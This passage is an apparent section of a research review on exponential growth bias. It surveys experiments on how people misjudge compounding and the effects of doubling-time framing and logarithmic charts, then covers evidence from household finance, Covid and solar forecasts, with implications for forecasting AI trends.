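Students under time pressure may be unusually bad at judging exponential growth, so Levy and Tasoff questioned a representative sample of Americans. They paid participants for accuracy and let them answer online with any help they liked, including spreadsheets, financial calculators and friends. By their estimate, 96 percent of participants underestimated compound growth to some degree, and a third ignored compounding completely.

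At everyday interest rates, the median accuracy of 0.53 leads to smaller errors than it might suggest. If something grows by 7 percent in each of ten periods, the total gain is 97 percent. By Levy and Tasoff's formula, the median American would expect 77 percent, and someone who ignores compounding would expect 70 percent. Such errors are expensive for someone saving for retirement, but they are far smaller than the hundredfold errors in the inflation experiment. So even though almost everyone is biased, we can't tell how wrong people will be without knowing the growth rate and the number of periods.

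There is other evidence that access to tools doesn't eliminate the bias. Foltice (2025), in *Exponential Growth Bias in an Inflationary World*, tested 354 American adults on savings and future prices, and found significant bias on both, with or without calculators. The bias was larger for future prices. Practice alone may not help much either. Levy and Tasoff had people earn, save and spend over a simulated lifetime, and saw no sign that participants learned during the experiment.

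### Whether people know they are wrong

A bias matters less if people notice it and get help. In another experiment, Levy and Tasoff offered to sell participants the correct answer to each question. The average error cost a participant $13.94, so setting aside any taste for gambling, someone who knew how wrong they were likely to be should have paid about that much to avoid it. Participants offered $5.76 on average. Levy and Tasoff calculate that participants expected to earn 74 percent more than they did.

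Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, asked what kind of help people think they need. They gave business students 14 questions about household finance, first without a calculator and then with one. They classed any error that remained with the calculator as conceptual, meaning that the student didn't know what to calculate or found the problem too complicated. They classed the error that the calculator removed as arithmetic. If the right answer is 200, and a student says 120 unaided and 180 with a calculator, the total error is 40 percent, of which 30 percentage points are arithmetic and 10 are conceptual.

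The questions ranged from the future value of a single investment, which the students should have known how to calculate, to a savings plan with yearly payments, for which most probably didn't know the formula. After each answer, the students estimated the probability that it was within 10 percent of the correct one. In the first round, they also said how much they would pay to have the calculator.

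Participants were strongly overconfident about their unaided answers. On average they still offered too much for a calculator, though overconfident people might be expected to pay too little, as Levy and Tasoff's participants did for correct answers. Their offers barely depended on how much the calculator helped. They wanted it most on questions that felt hard, where it was often of little use because they didn't know what to type into it. A calculator can even make answers worse. Foltice and Langer had found in earlier work that some people trust a wrong formula over common sense once they can compute it exactly.

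The students noticed that some questions were difficult, but they were bad at telling why. This is less reassuring than if they had noticed no difficulty at all, because someone who blames the arithmetic will think the problem is solved once a computer does it.

### Education and mathematical skill

If AI experts are an exception, it is presumably because they know more mathematics. The evidence on whether that helps is mixed. Levy and Tasoff found no relationship between accuracy and either education or age. Ciccione and colleagues found that people with more mathematical knowledge underestimated noisy exponentials less. These findings are compatible, because a law degree and a physics degree count as the same amount of education but involve different amounts of mathematics.

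Another study of graphs, *Is my visualization better than yours?*, is harder to reconcile with a protective effect. It found no difference before training between people with more and less mathematical education, though the better-educated group learned more from the training. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a review of this literature, notes that researchers have also found the bias among people with an advanced education in mathematics. Perhaps mathematical training helps people correct their first impression without changing the impression itself. A mathematician who glances at a chart could then be as wrong as anyone, and would do better only after calculating.

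Experience with fast growth seems to reduce underestimation. Keren repeated the inflation questions in Israel, where people had recently lived through high inflation. Participants there gave higher answers than the Canadians, and Jones shows that these answers lay above the quadratic curve instead of below it, though still short of the correct values. Wagenaar and Sagaria had seen a similar effect in their 1975 experiments, but according to Timmers and Wagenaar, experience in those experiments mainly made people readier to give large numbers and hardly made them more sensitive to how fast the particular series was growing.

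An AI researcher who has been surprised by several benchmarks in a row might likewise learn to raise all their forecasts, including those for quantities that are levelling off. They would look less biased on average, because more of their forecasts would be high enough, but they would still be poor at telling one growth rate from another.

### Professionals with data and software

The growth rates in these experiments are comparable to those seen in AI. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, slightly faster than the pollution index. If an expert extended such a trend as the students did, the forecast for five years ahead would be far too low.

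But most experts who forecast AI for a living wouldn't have to extend it that way. They can plot the data on a logarithmic scale, fit a line and read off the answer, which removes the arithmetic and much of the conceptual difficulty that the business students struggled with. The calculator experiments show that lay people often fail even with a calculator, but a calculator helps only someone who already knows which calculation to do, so these experiments don't show that the experts' method fails. The laboratory results apply more naturally to an AI researcher who answers a survey from memory, in about a minute per question, than to the same researcher writing a paper on trends.

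AI forecasters most need to find out how fast a trend is growing and whether it will last, but the experiments that state the growth rate give participants both answers. To test experts directly for exponential growth bias, an experimenter would have to give them the growth rate, tell them to assume it continues, and ask them for the result both with and without their usual software.

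## Experiments on correcting the bias: training, framing and graph scales

Some simple changes to how exponential growth is presented make people's estimates much more accurate. Doubling times and logarithmic charts are the two best known, and specialist AI forecasters already use both. But few corrections removed the bias completely, and several pushed estimates too high. Anything that raises people's estimates will seem to correct underestimation, but it helps only as long as growth continues.

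### Growth rates and doubling times

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, questioned 459 students at Swiss universities, none of whom studied science or engineering. This was in late March 2020, when Switzerland had closed its schools and non-essential shops. The students imagined a country with 974 infections. Some read that infections grew by 26 percent a day, and others read that they doubled every three days, which is the same rate apart from rounding. About half estimated how many people would be infected after 30 days, and the rest estimated how long it would take to reach 1 million. Everyone also answered for a slower epidemic, and the researchers asked them not to use calculators.

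| Question | Growth described as | Median answer | Correct answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many after 30 days? | 26 percent a day | 15,000 | 999,253 | 90% |
| How many after 30 days? | Doubling every 3 days | 256,000 | 997,376 | 67% |
| How many after 30 days? | 9 percent a day | 5,000 | 12,923 | 65% |
| How many after 30 days? | Doubling every 8 days | 15,000 | 13,105 | 41% |
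| How long until 1 million? | 26 percent a day | 30 days | 30 days | 42% |
| How long until 1 million? | Doubling every 3 days | 30 days | 30 days | 21% |
| How long until 1 million? | 9 percent a day | 90 days | 80 days | 54% |
| How long until 1 million? | Doubling every 8 days | 80 days | 80 days | 28% |

For the fast epidemic, framing growth in doubling times cut the median error from a factor of 67 to a factor of 4, but two thirds of the students still answered too low. For the slow epidemic, the median answer became 14 percent too high. Thirty days contain 3.75 doublings of eight days each, and rounding that up to four gives an answer of about 15,600, so the overestimate probably doesn't mean that doubling times make people exaggerate.

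The remaining error for the fast epidemic may also come from miscounting. The median answer, 256,000, is what you get by doubling 1,000 eight times, but the problem calls for ten doublings. Someone who made this mistake would understand compounding but have lost count of the doublings.

Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to have protected the students from it. At the end of the study, the researchers asked them how they thought other participants had answered the question about the fast epidemic. Among those who had estimated numbers of cases, 83 percent of the growth-rate group and 91 percent of the doubling-time group thought that most others had answered too low, but most of these students had also answered too low themselves.

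The students were even worse at comparing two speeds of growth. Schonger and Sele asked how many infections the country would avoid in 30 days if it lengthened the doubling time from three days to eight. The median answer was 82,000, and the correct answer is about 984,000. The group's median estimates for the two epidemics, 256,000 and 15,000, imply a difference of about 240,000. So people can know that growth is exponential, and even estimate it tolerably well, but still underestimate how much a change in its speed matters. This is relevant to AI because forecasters like Todd have had to choose between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one.

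### Why "when?" is easier than "how many?"

The students' median estimate of how long the fast epidemic would take to reach 1 million cases was exactly right, regardless of how the researchers described the growth. Timmers and Wagenaar had seen people do well at naming a date when numbers were falling, and these students did well when numbers were rising.

Both questions concern the same curve, but the arithmetic is different. Going from 974 cases to 1 million takes ten doublings, which at three days each is 30 days. To get the number of cases, a person has to double 974 ten times, and any error is doubled at each later step. Someone who stops two doublings short is off by six days in the first calculation and by a factor of four in the second. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, recommends counting doublings for this reason. If cases have risen from 500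 to 1,000 in a week, 8,000 is only three more doublings, or three weeks, away, even though it seems far off.

That can't be the whole explanation, because it would reduce errors without eliminating them. Someone who expects 15,000 cases after 30 days is in effect assuming growth of 9.5 percent a day. At that rate, the epidemic would take 76 days to reach 1 million cases. Someone who adds the first day's 253 new cases every day would expect it to take almost eleven years. The median student asked when cases would reach 1 million said 30 days, so these students must have either reasoned differently from those who underestimated the growth or guessed.

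Guessing could explain the advantage of asking "when?". A month is a natural guess for how long an epidemic takes to get out of hand, but no number of infections comes to mind as easily. The advantage was much smaller for the slow epidemic, where the correct answer was a less obvious 80 days. Among students who saw growth rates, 54 percent underestimated growth on the "when?" question and 65 percent on the "how many?" question, a difference that could be due to chance.

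Exponential growth bias can also lead people to overestimate how much time a policy gains. Students who saw growth rates thought that slowing the epidemic would gain the country 60 days, when it would gain 50. This could be because their median answer was right for the fast epidemic but ten days too late for the slow one.

Another reason for caution is that a framing can reduce underestimation without making answers more precise. McGowan, Lunn and Robertson (2019), in *Underestimation of money growth and pensions*, showed 96 people in Dublin two savers, one of whom started later, and asked them to make the two pension pots equal at age 65. Some participants had to fill in how much the later saver must put in, and others the age at which that saver must start. With regular monthly savings, people underestimated growth in 74 percent of answers about money and 59 percent of answers about age,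 but the answers about age were no more precise.

McGowan and colleagues suspect that people stayed too close to the number they were given. People who don't go far enough above the first saver's monthly payment will seem to underestimate growth, while people who don't go far enough above the first saver's age will seem to overestimate it. If this explanation is right, the second mistake partly hid the bias when the question asked about time. The same could happen when a question about AI mentions a year.

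### Warnings and step-by-step estimates

In the second half of March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast tried to teach Americans about exponential growth, as reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020). Their first study only measured the bias. Participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the past five days, and their average guesses rose in nearly a straight line. The guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 46 percent. Participants were therefore mistaken about the shape of the growth, rather than just playing the epidemic down.

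In the second study, a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine cases growing at a steady pace reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The warning also said that US cases were doubling every three days, information the comparison group didn't get. Most of Schonger and Sele's students seemed to know about the bias and still fell for it, which suggests that the doubling time reduced the bias more than the rest of the warning did.

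The third study is a cleaner test because everyone received the current number of cases and the doubling time. One group estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead in a single step. The other group first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, so that each step was one doubling. On average, their final estimates were 2.73 times as high as the first group's. In both the second and third studies, people who got the help also supported social distancing more than those who didn't.

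Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the step-by-step exercise with 124 German students in November 2020, after months of news about exponential growth. Most had only recently finished school mathematics. The researchers told them that the United States had 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and 50,000 three days later, and asked for the number on 9 April. Students who got a hint to keep doubling, and space to write down the steps, gave estimates 142 percent higher than the other students did. Their approval of limits on meeting other people was also about 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the hint and writing space had little or no effect on support for masks, closing restaurants and part-remote teaching.

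Jäckle and Ettensperger also think that 10 to 15 percent of the participants in the original study, whom Lammers and colleagues had recruited online, clicked at random or didn't read the question properly. Random answers in this task tend to be very high, so they raise the average and can make participants seem to understand exponential growth. The students in the replication showed no such pattern, and the effect among them was nearly as large, so the benefit of small steps seems real.

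But a higher estimate is not always a better forecast. The correct answer to the German students' exercise was 1.6 million cases, five doublings from 50,000. *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation* (Banerjee and Majumdar, 2020) reports 556,676 cases in the United States on 11 April, two days after the date in the question. The doubling time had lengthened, so a student who did the exercise perfectly would have given about three times the reported count.

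### Feedback, practice and rules of thumb

Banerjee and Majumdar used those case counts, without naming the country, to compare several corrections. They recruited 700 people in India online, and most of them saw the number of cases on days 0, 5 and 10 (338, 1,312 and 4,661) and predicted the number on day 35. The average prediction was 33,325 without help and 118,844 among those who predicted in five-day steps, which is much closer but still less than a quarter of the true figure.

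Other participants also worked in steps, but after each one they learned the true number and how far off they were. Their final predictions averaged about 500,000, whether the feedback came as numbers or graphs, and the remaining error was not statistically significant. A fourth group saw a range from a statistical model before each prediction and did about as well, at 480,460. Banerjee and Majumdar conclude that feedback and model forecasts eliminated the bias.

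This comparison overstates how much the feedback helped. By the time the participants who got feedback predicted day 35, they had already seen the true number for day 30, so they were forecasting five days ahead while the group without help was forecasting 25. When Banerjee and Majumdar measured the error separately for each step, it was much smaller than without feedback but still significant. People make better short forecasts when they can see the latest figure, but this doesn't show that they learned to make better long ones. The group given the model's range had already been shown most of the answer.

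In the same data, if cases had kept growing at the average rate of the first ten days, there would have been about 3.3 million by day 35, six times the true number. This pure exponential forecast would have missed by a larger ratio than the biased forecasts of people who predicted in steps, which were too low by a factor of nearly five.

Calculators can reduce the bias without making people more accurate. McGowan and colleagues asked 180 people in Dublin which of two savers would have more money at 65, one who started young or one who started later but paid in more. People tended to favour the late starter, as they would if they underestimated compounding. Four minutes with a calculator that showed the cost of delay in euros cut this tendency by more than half, but only among people with a degree. A calculator that showed how long a person could wait had no effect. All three groups, including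 the one with no calculator, got about 76 percent of the choices right, but the mistakes of those who had used the euro calculator were more evenly split between the two savers.

Schonger and Sele recommend a simpler tool, the rule of 72. Dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time, so a quantity growing 9 percent a day doubles about every eight days. McGowan and colleagues cite an unpublished study by Eisenstein and Hoch in which experts often used the rule and teaching it to others raised the share of correct answers.

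At the speeds common in AI, the rule of 72 makes people overestimate growth unless they apply it to the growth rate over a short period. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by about 228 percent a year, and dividing 72 by 228 gives a doubling time of less than four months. Someone who used that figure would expect the horizon to grow ninefold in a year, but it actually grows 3.3-fold. Using the monthly growth rate of 10.4 percent instead gives a doubling time of 6.9 months, which is very close to the correct seven.

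All the experiments on warnings, steps, feedback and calculators tested people in the same session as the correction. They don't show whether anyone would still do better a month later, or on a problem unlike the one they had practised.

### Logarithmic charts

Showing people a graph doesn't by itself reduce the bias. Levy and Tasoff found that a simple graphical aid left it in place, and *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020) found that people predicted Covid cases better from raw numbers than from a graph. A logarithmic scale should help more, because exponential growth appears on it as a straight line, which people extend well.

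*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* tested this with 122 people, who each saw 20 charts of an imaginary epidemic's first 20 days and estimated the number of cases on day 30. Half the charts had a logarithmic vertical axis and half a linear one, and the researchers explained both scales beforehand. The axis stopped at 1,000 in half the charts, which suited the data, and ran to 10,000 in the other half, as if to fit in another country with a more advanced epidemic.

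At the slowest average growth rate, 31 percent a day, estimates from logarithmic charts were close to correct, while estimates from ordinary charts were far too low. The advantage shrank as growth got faster. At 36 percent and above, people underestimated on all the charts, and a logarithmic chart was no longer clearly better than an ordinary one with a suitable axis. Estimates were worst on an ordinary scale with the axis running to 10,000, which squashes early growth into a flat line at the bottom. Changing the range of a logarithmic axis made no difference.

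*Is my visualization better than yours?* found a different error. It showed 95 Lithuanian students, about half in computer science and half in foreign languages, made-up case numbers for three countries on either an ordinary or a logarithmic scale. When asked which of two countries a third would come to resemble, 96 percent of those with the logarithmic chart were right, compared with 60 percent of those with the ordinary one. But when they had to estimate the number for day 10, students with the ordinary chart guessed too low and those with the logarithmic chart guessed too high. The correct answer was 640, and the average estimates were about 350 on the ordinary scale and, judging by the estimated difference between the groups, about 1,100 on the logarithmic one. Both averages were wrong by nearly the same factor.

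Part of the overestimate may come from misreading the axis. The point halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic scale is 316, but someone who reads the scale like a ruler will say 550. This mistake is common, and it always makes the number too high, even if the person has extended the line perfectly. Only 42 percent of the students with the logarithmic chart could read a point halfway between those two marks, compared with 86 percent who could read the same value on the ordinary chart. But misreading alone would turn 640 into about 830, so something else must also have pushed the estimates up.

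Answers improved after a short lesson on two slides, especially among the computer scientists. On the ordinary chart, their average prediction for day 10 rose from 414 to 615, while the language students' rose from 282 to 406. On the logarithmic chart, the share of computer scientists who could read the halfway point rose from 35 to 89 percent, while the share of language students rose only from 50 to 58 percent. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the lesson, because everyone answered the same questions about the same data again, the charts had extra labels, and no comparison group repeated the questions without the lesson.

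The general public has even more trouble with logarithmic scales. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 Americans the US death toll up to 18 April 2020 on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. By their regression estimates, 84 percent of people with the linear chart and 41 percent with the logarithmic chart could say in which of two weeks deaths had risen more. For an invented disease, which nobody could have known about from the news, the figures were 92 and 10 percent. People with the logarithmic chart also predicted more deaths a week ahead, and fewer of their predictions were reasonable. In interviews for *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, 21 of 29 people, some of them health professionals, found a logarithmic scale of individual risk confusing or unfair.

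Romano and colleagues recommend linear scales for the public, which need not contradict the experiments with exponential curves. US deaths were no longer growing by a constant percentage in mid-April, so the logarithmic line was flattening and people had no straight line to extend. A logarithmic chart helps people forecast when growth is exponential and they can read the axis. Its effect on opinions is unclear. Romano and colleagues found that the scale changed people's policy preferences, while *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* reports no effect on support for confinement.

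### Corrections that AI forecasters already use

METR reports time horizons as a doubling time and plots them on a logarithmic scale, and Amodei phrases his argument about AI progress in doublings. Anyone who forecasts from such material already has the most effective correction tested in these experiments. The median estimate of 15,000 cases instead of 1 million is therefore weak evidence of how such a person would extend METR's trend. The corrections don't apply as well to benchmark scores, though, because a percentage can't keep doubling.

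McGowan and colleagues came close to testing experts without this help. At a conference on economics and psychology, they gave 39 researchers 30 seconds, and no calculator, to say what €1,000 would be worth after 30 years at 5 percent interest. The correct answer is €4,322, and the median answer was €4,500. A quarter of the researchers said about €2,500 (the answer without compounding) or less, and another quarter said about €17,000 or more. As a group they had no bias, but half of them were badly wrong. If AI experts are similar, the median of a survey could look well calibrated even though many respondents can't judge exponential growth by intuition.

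At 5 percent a year, €1,000 doubles only about twice in 30 years, so this test involved much slower growth than AI trends do. Doubling times and logarithmic charts also don't prevent people from misjudging the growth rate. If time horizons double every seven months, someone who thinks they double every eight will expect 180-fold growth in five years instead of 380-fold.

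## Evidence from savings, epidemics and energy

Outside the laboratory, people rarely know the growth rate in advance, but they have more time to think, can ask for advice and may have a lot at stake. Field evidence suggests that exponential growth bias costs ordinary households money. Professional forecasters have also greatly underestimated some quantities, notably Covid deaths and solar power, but most of their errors don't seem to come from a failure to understand compounding.

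### Household borrowing and saving

In 1983 the US Survey of Consumer Finances asked people to imagine buying $1,000 worth of furniture and repaying the dealer in 12 monthly instalments. They guessed the total they would pay, and then the interest rate this implied. Stango and Zinman compared the two answers in *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*. The most common total was $1,200, which implies a rate of 35 percent a year. The rate is higher than 20 percent because the borrower repays part of the loan every month and so owes only about half of it on average. But the most common guess was 18 percent. When the payments implied a rate of 50 percent, the typical guess was about 30 points too low. Over 99 percent of all errors were underestimates.

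Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, argue that exponential growth bias can explain both this mistake and people's tendency to underestimate what an investment will be worth. They found that more-biased households borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households. According to Levy and Tasoff, these households also had more short-term debt relative to their income, a smaller share of their assets in stocks and lower net worth. Levy and Tasoff add in a later version of their paper that the households' long-term debt was no different.

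The furniture question, however, is an indirect measure of the bias. Someone can get it wrong by forgetting that the debt shrinks, without misjudging compounding. Most people gave an interest rate close to what lenders charged at the time, so their score depended heavily on the total they had guessed first. An answer of 18 percent was right for a guess of $1,100 but far too low for a guess of $1,500, which implies about 81 percent. Stango and Zinman note that nearly all the variation in their measure comes from the guessed payments. Some people may expect to pay a lot because lenders have charged them a lot before, which could by itself leave them with more debt and less savings.

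In *Predicting Retirement Savings Using Survey Measures of Exponential-Growth Bias and Present Bias*, Goda, Levy and colleagues (2018) measured the bias more directly by asking 2,315 Americans five questions about compound interest and paying them for accurate answers. About 32 percent ignored compounding, 39 percent allowed for some of it, 20 percent were accurate and 9 percent overestimated growth. Most could earn up to $3 a question. A small, randomly chosen group could earn five times as much but did not do significantly better, so lack of effort probably wasn't the main cause of the errors.

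People whose bias was one standard deviation larger had about $20,000 less in retirement savings at age 65, or 11 percent, after accounting for income, education, financial literacy and general cognitive ability. The difference between ignoring compounding and understanding it fully is about two standard deviations, which would mean roughly 22 percent less in savings. Levy and Tasoff had found a larger gap in their own survey, where people who ignored compounding had 38 percent less in life savings than people with full accuracy.

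Goda and colleagues found no evidence that more-biased people contributed less to their savings. Lower contributions would be the most obvious link between the bias and lower savings, because the bias can make regular contributions look less worthwhile. More-biased people did take out more payday loans, which are short-term loans at very high interest rates. This borrowing could partly explain their lower savings, but so could some trait that the survey didn't measure. Neither survey can show that the bias caused the lower savings.

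### Trials that explained compounding

Another study by Stango and Zinman comes closer to showing cause. US law requires lenders to state a loan's annual interest rate, but regulators enforced this more strictly for some lenders than for others. The study included households that had loans from both kinds of lender, so differences between households couldn't explain the results. Its findings suggest that compulsory disclosure can stop lenders from exploiting people's misjudgement of interest rates. But households chose their own lenders, so this wasn't a true experiment.

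Randomised trials avoid that problem, and Goda and colleagues cite two in which an intervention designed to address the bias raised retirement savings. In one, Changcheng Song's field experiment in rural China (*Financial Illiteracy and Pension Contributions*), explaining compound interest to people raised their pension contributions by roughly 40 percent. The effect was larger among people who had underestimated compound interest than among those who had overestimated it. If the explanation had worked only by reminding people to save, it should have had about the same effect on both groups.

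The other trial, by Goda, Manchester and Sojourner (2014), had a much smaller effect. They sent University of Minnesota employees projections of how extra contributions would add to their retirement income, along with help changing their contributions. This raised average contributions by about $85 a year. The employees didn't need to understand compounding, because the projections did the calculation for them, and many people don't change their pension contributions whatever they know about interest.

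These trials are the best evidence that the bias affects real decisions, but they concern people making financial choices for themselves. Stango and Zinman found that more-biased households used financial advice more and benefited more from it. This would make sense if advisers can do the calculations that their clients get wrong, and an expert forecaster is more like the adviser than the client.

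### Expert forecasts of Covid

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports predictions that 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public made in April 2020 about what would happen by the end of the year. The experts were epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and a virologist. The table gives the median answers, with a separate column for the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test.

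| Forecast for the UK in 2020 | Public | Most numerate quarter | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 | 75,346 |
| Infections | 250,000 | 800,000 | 4 million | About 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections | 40 | 30 | 9.5 | About 11.8 |

Experts underestimated deaths by a factor of 2.5 and the public by a factor of 3.8. The public's median forecast for infections was much further off, too low by a factor of about 25. (Recchia and colleagues estimated the actual number of infections by dividing deaths by the estimated fatality rate.) The public came closer on deaths partly because two mistakes offset each other. They expected far too few infections but thought each one was more than three times as deadly as it was.

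Being good with numbers helped only a little. The most numerate quarter's median estimate of infections was still one-fifth of the experts' median, even though mathematical skill should have helped with compounding. Experts probably knew more about the disease, including early estimates of how many infected people died. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that in a British survey from March 2020, healthcare workers also underestimated the pandemic less than other people did, although they don't usually model epidemics.

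The experts' forecast of 30,000 deaths was too low, but linear extrapolation wouldn't explain the error. Britain was already in lockdown, and nobody expected deaths to keep growing exponentially until December. Deaths doubling every week from 10,000 would have exceeded the country's population of 67 million in about three months. Experts had to judge how well the lockdown would work and what would happen when it ended. About 41,000 people had died by late summer, and a second wave accounted for most of the year's remaining deaths. An expert could have been nearly right about the first wave and still been far off on the year's total.

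A better test comes from the weeks when US COVID-19 cases really were growing very fast. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes weekly surveys of about 19 specialists in modelling infectious disease, run from mid-February to mid-May 2020. On Monday or Tuesday, the specialists forecast the total number of cases that would be reported by that Sunday. In the first four surveys, their combined median forecast was 51 percent too low on average.

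That could be exponential growth bias, but it could equally be an error about the growth rate. If cases double every two days, they grow eightfold in six days, and someone who adds the first day's increase every day will forecast 56 percent too few. If cases double every three days, the same method gives a six-day forecast that is 36 percent too low, while a forecaster who thinks they double every six days will be 50 percent too low. As with most AI forecasts, one date isn't enough to tell which error it was.

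The modellers' longer forecasts are hard to explain by linear thinking. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, they put the probability of more than 250,000 deaths by the end of the year at about 45 percent. Repeating the latest week's deaths every week until then would have given a far lower total. Across five surveys, their median forecasts ran from about 150,000 to just over 250,000. These were below the 336,802 deaths reported, but that number was always within their stated range. By comparison, a computer model that the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

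The modellers may have done worse on cases because reported cases depend on testing as well as infection. They estimated that 6 to 16 percent of infections had been detected, but some later analyses suggest the share may at first have been as low as 0.1 percent. Reported cases could rise faster than infections as laboratories expanded testing, and a modeller who understood how epidemics compound could still misjudge the speed of that expansion.

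The forecasts improved after the first four surveys, and the average error over the remaining nine was 2.5 percent. McAndrew and Reich link the improvement to the weekly feedback that the modellers had begun to receive. But the average understates the typical size of the errors, because high forecasts cancel out low ones. Recchia and colleagues found another large miss in the fifth survey, from 16 and 17 March. The modellers' 80 percent range for reported cases on 22 March ended at 24,180, but the actual number was 33,404. The number for 29 March was higher than 15 of the 18 modellers had thought possible. Case growth also slowed in the following weeks, which would have made forecasting easier even if the modellers had learned nothing.

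Specialist knowledge didn't always beat general forecasting skill. In early May 2020, the modellers' median forecast for US Covid deaths that year was 256,000, which was closer to the actual number than the median of 197,000 on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions. But Recchia and colleagues also cite a comparison in which Metaculus forecasters did better than specialists on several Covid questions. In Germany, Poland and the UK, people tended to forecast Covid cases better than statistical models but did worse on deaths than a combination of several models, according to *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*.

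### Epidemics that grew more slowly

Forecasters made the opposite mistake during the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Recchia and colleagues report that only 37 percent of published forecasts came within 50 percent of the actual number of deaths. Four of seven "best case" scenarios still predicted too many. This error would be surprising if forecasters were generally prone to linear extrapolation, and it shows what can happen when they take exponential growth for granted.

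Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, used simulations to study how much harm this assumption does. They started from the equation

C′(t) = r × C(t)^p,

where C(t) is the total number of cases so far, C′(t) is the rate of new cases, and r sets the speed of growth. The exponent p lies between 0 and 1. When p = 1, new cases are proportional to existing cases, and growth is exponential. When p = 0, the number of new cases stays the same, and the total is a straight line. In between, the total keeps accelerating, but its percentage growth rate falls.

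One of their simulated epidemics had p = 0.96 and r = 0.4 a day. Starting from one case, the formula gives about 217 cases after 15 days and 18,000 after 30. The growth rate falls from 0.40 to 0.32 a day over the first 15 days, which would be easy to miss in noisy data. Someone who assumed that growth in those 15 days was exponential would expect the total to multiply by 217 again, reaching about 47,000, which is 2.6 times too high. Someone who assumed that each later day would add as many new cases as day 15 would expect only about 1,300, which is 14 times too low. When growth is almost exponential, assuming exactly exponential growth is still much better than assuming linear growth.

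Collecting more data helps only if the forecaster also checks whether growth is exponential. Chowell and Viboud found that when they fitted an exponential to a longer stretch of an epidemic, their estimates of r became more biased and the curve fitted the data less well. The estimates improved with more data when they allowed p to vary.

Growth in many real outbreaks has been far from exponential. Chowell and Viboud report values of p, which is 1 for exponential growth, above 0.85 for the 1918 influenza pandemic in San Francisco and a plague epidemic in Bombay, but about 0.5 for HIV in Japan. Ebola outbreaks in West African districts averaged about 0.6, with some close to 1 and others near 0.1. At p = 0.5, new cases rise by the same amount in each period, so the total follows a quadratic curve. Jones thought that people often mistake exponential growth for quadratic growth, but a quadratic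 forecast would be correct for an outbreak like this.

Kollosche and Meyerhöfer (2021) argue in *COVID-19, mathematics education, and the evaluation of expert knowledge* that German experts and journalists were wrong to warn of exponential growth. They plotted the number of people who fell ill each day before Germany's first lockdown. A straight line accounted for 96 percent of the variation in these numbers, and an exponential curve for only 42 percent. They suggest that people used the exponential function because they knew it from school, and that it made the outlook more alarming than the data justified.

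Their result is a useful warning, but it supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. A straight line through *daily* cases means that total cases are still accelerating, so it doesn't show that people were right to expect the total to rise steadily. As they point out, people also seem to have become more careful before the lockdown began. The experts were warning about what would happen without special measures, and data from a period when people were already changing their behaviour can't show whether the experts were right. A curve that fits past cases well may still forecast the next few weeks badly.

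### Solar power and the cost of energy

The best-known run of low expert forecasts comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of mostly rich countries. In its 2010 *World Energy Outlook*, the IEA's main scenario was for the world to reach 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. The world passed that level in early 2015, according to a review of the agency's projections published that year by Metayer, Breyer and Fell. By the end of 2024, it had about 1,865 gigawatts, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency, about ten times as much as in the scenario.

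The shape of the error fits exponential growth bias very well. The world had about 23 gigawatts at the end of 2009, so the scenario implied adding only about 10 gigawatts a year. Later editions started from higher levels but again projected that annual additions would stay roughly flat, which makes total capacity a straight line. Actual capacity grew by an average of 34 percent a year from 2009 to 2024. (Pure extrapolation would also have missed, but by less. Capacity had been growing by more than 40 percent a year, and 40 percent for another 15 years would have given about 3,600 gigawatts, nearly twice the true figure.)

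But the IEA's line came from a detailed computer model, and the agency says its scenarios show where a given set of policies would lead and are not forecasts. The main scenario in 2010 assumed that governments would carry out the plans they had already announced. Solar power then depended heavily on subsidies. If a model includes only announced support, and governments keep announcing more, its projections will be too low year after year. The result is a straight line, even if everyone involved understands compounding.

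Policy assumptions probably don't explain all of the error, because forecasts of costs were wrong too. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) covers 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6 percent a year, and none was as much as 6 percent. The actual fall was 15 percent a year. Over ten years, the average projection would leave costs at 77 percent of their starting level and the fastest would leave them at just over half, but they fell to about 20 percent.

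These cost projections are strong evidence against the bias as a general explanation. A forecaster who knew that costs were falling by 15 percent a year, but neglected compounding as Levy and Tasoff's participants did with shrinking assets, would subtract 15 percent of the original cost every year and expect solar power to be free within seven years. The bias should therefore have made the projections too low, but they were far too high because the models assumed too slow a rate of decline.

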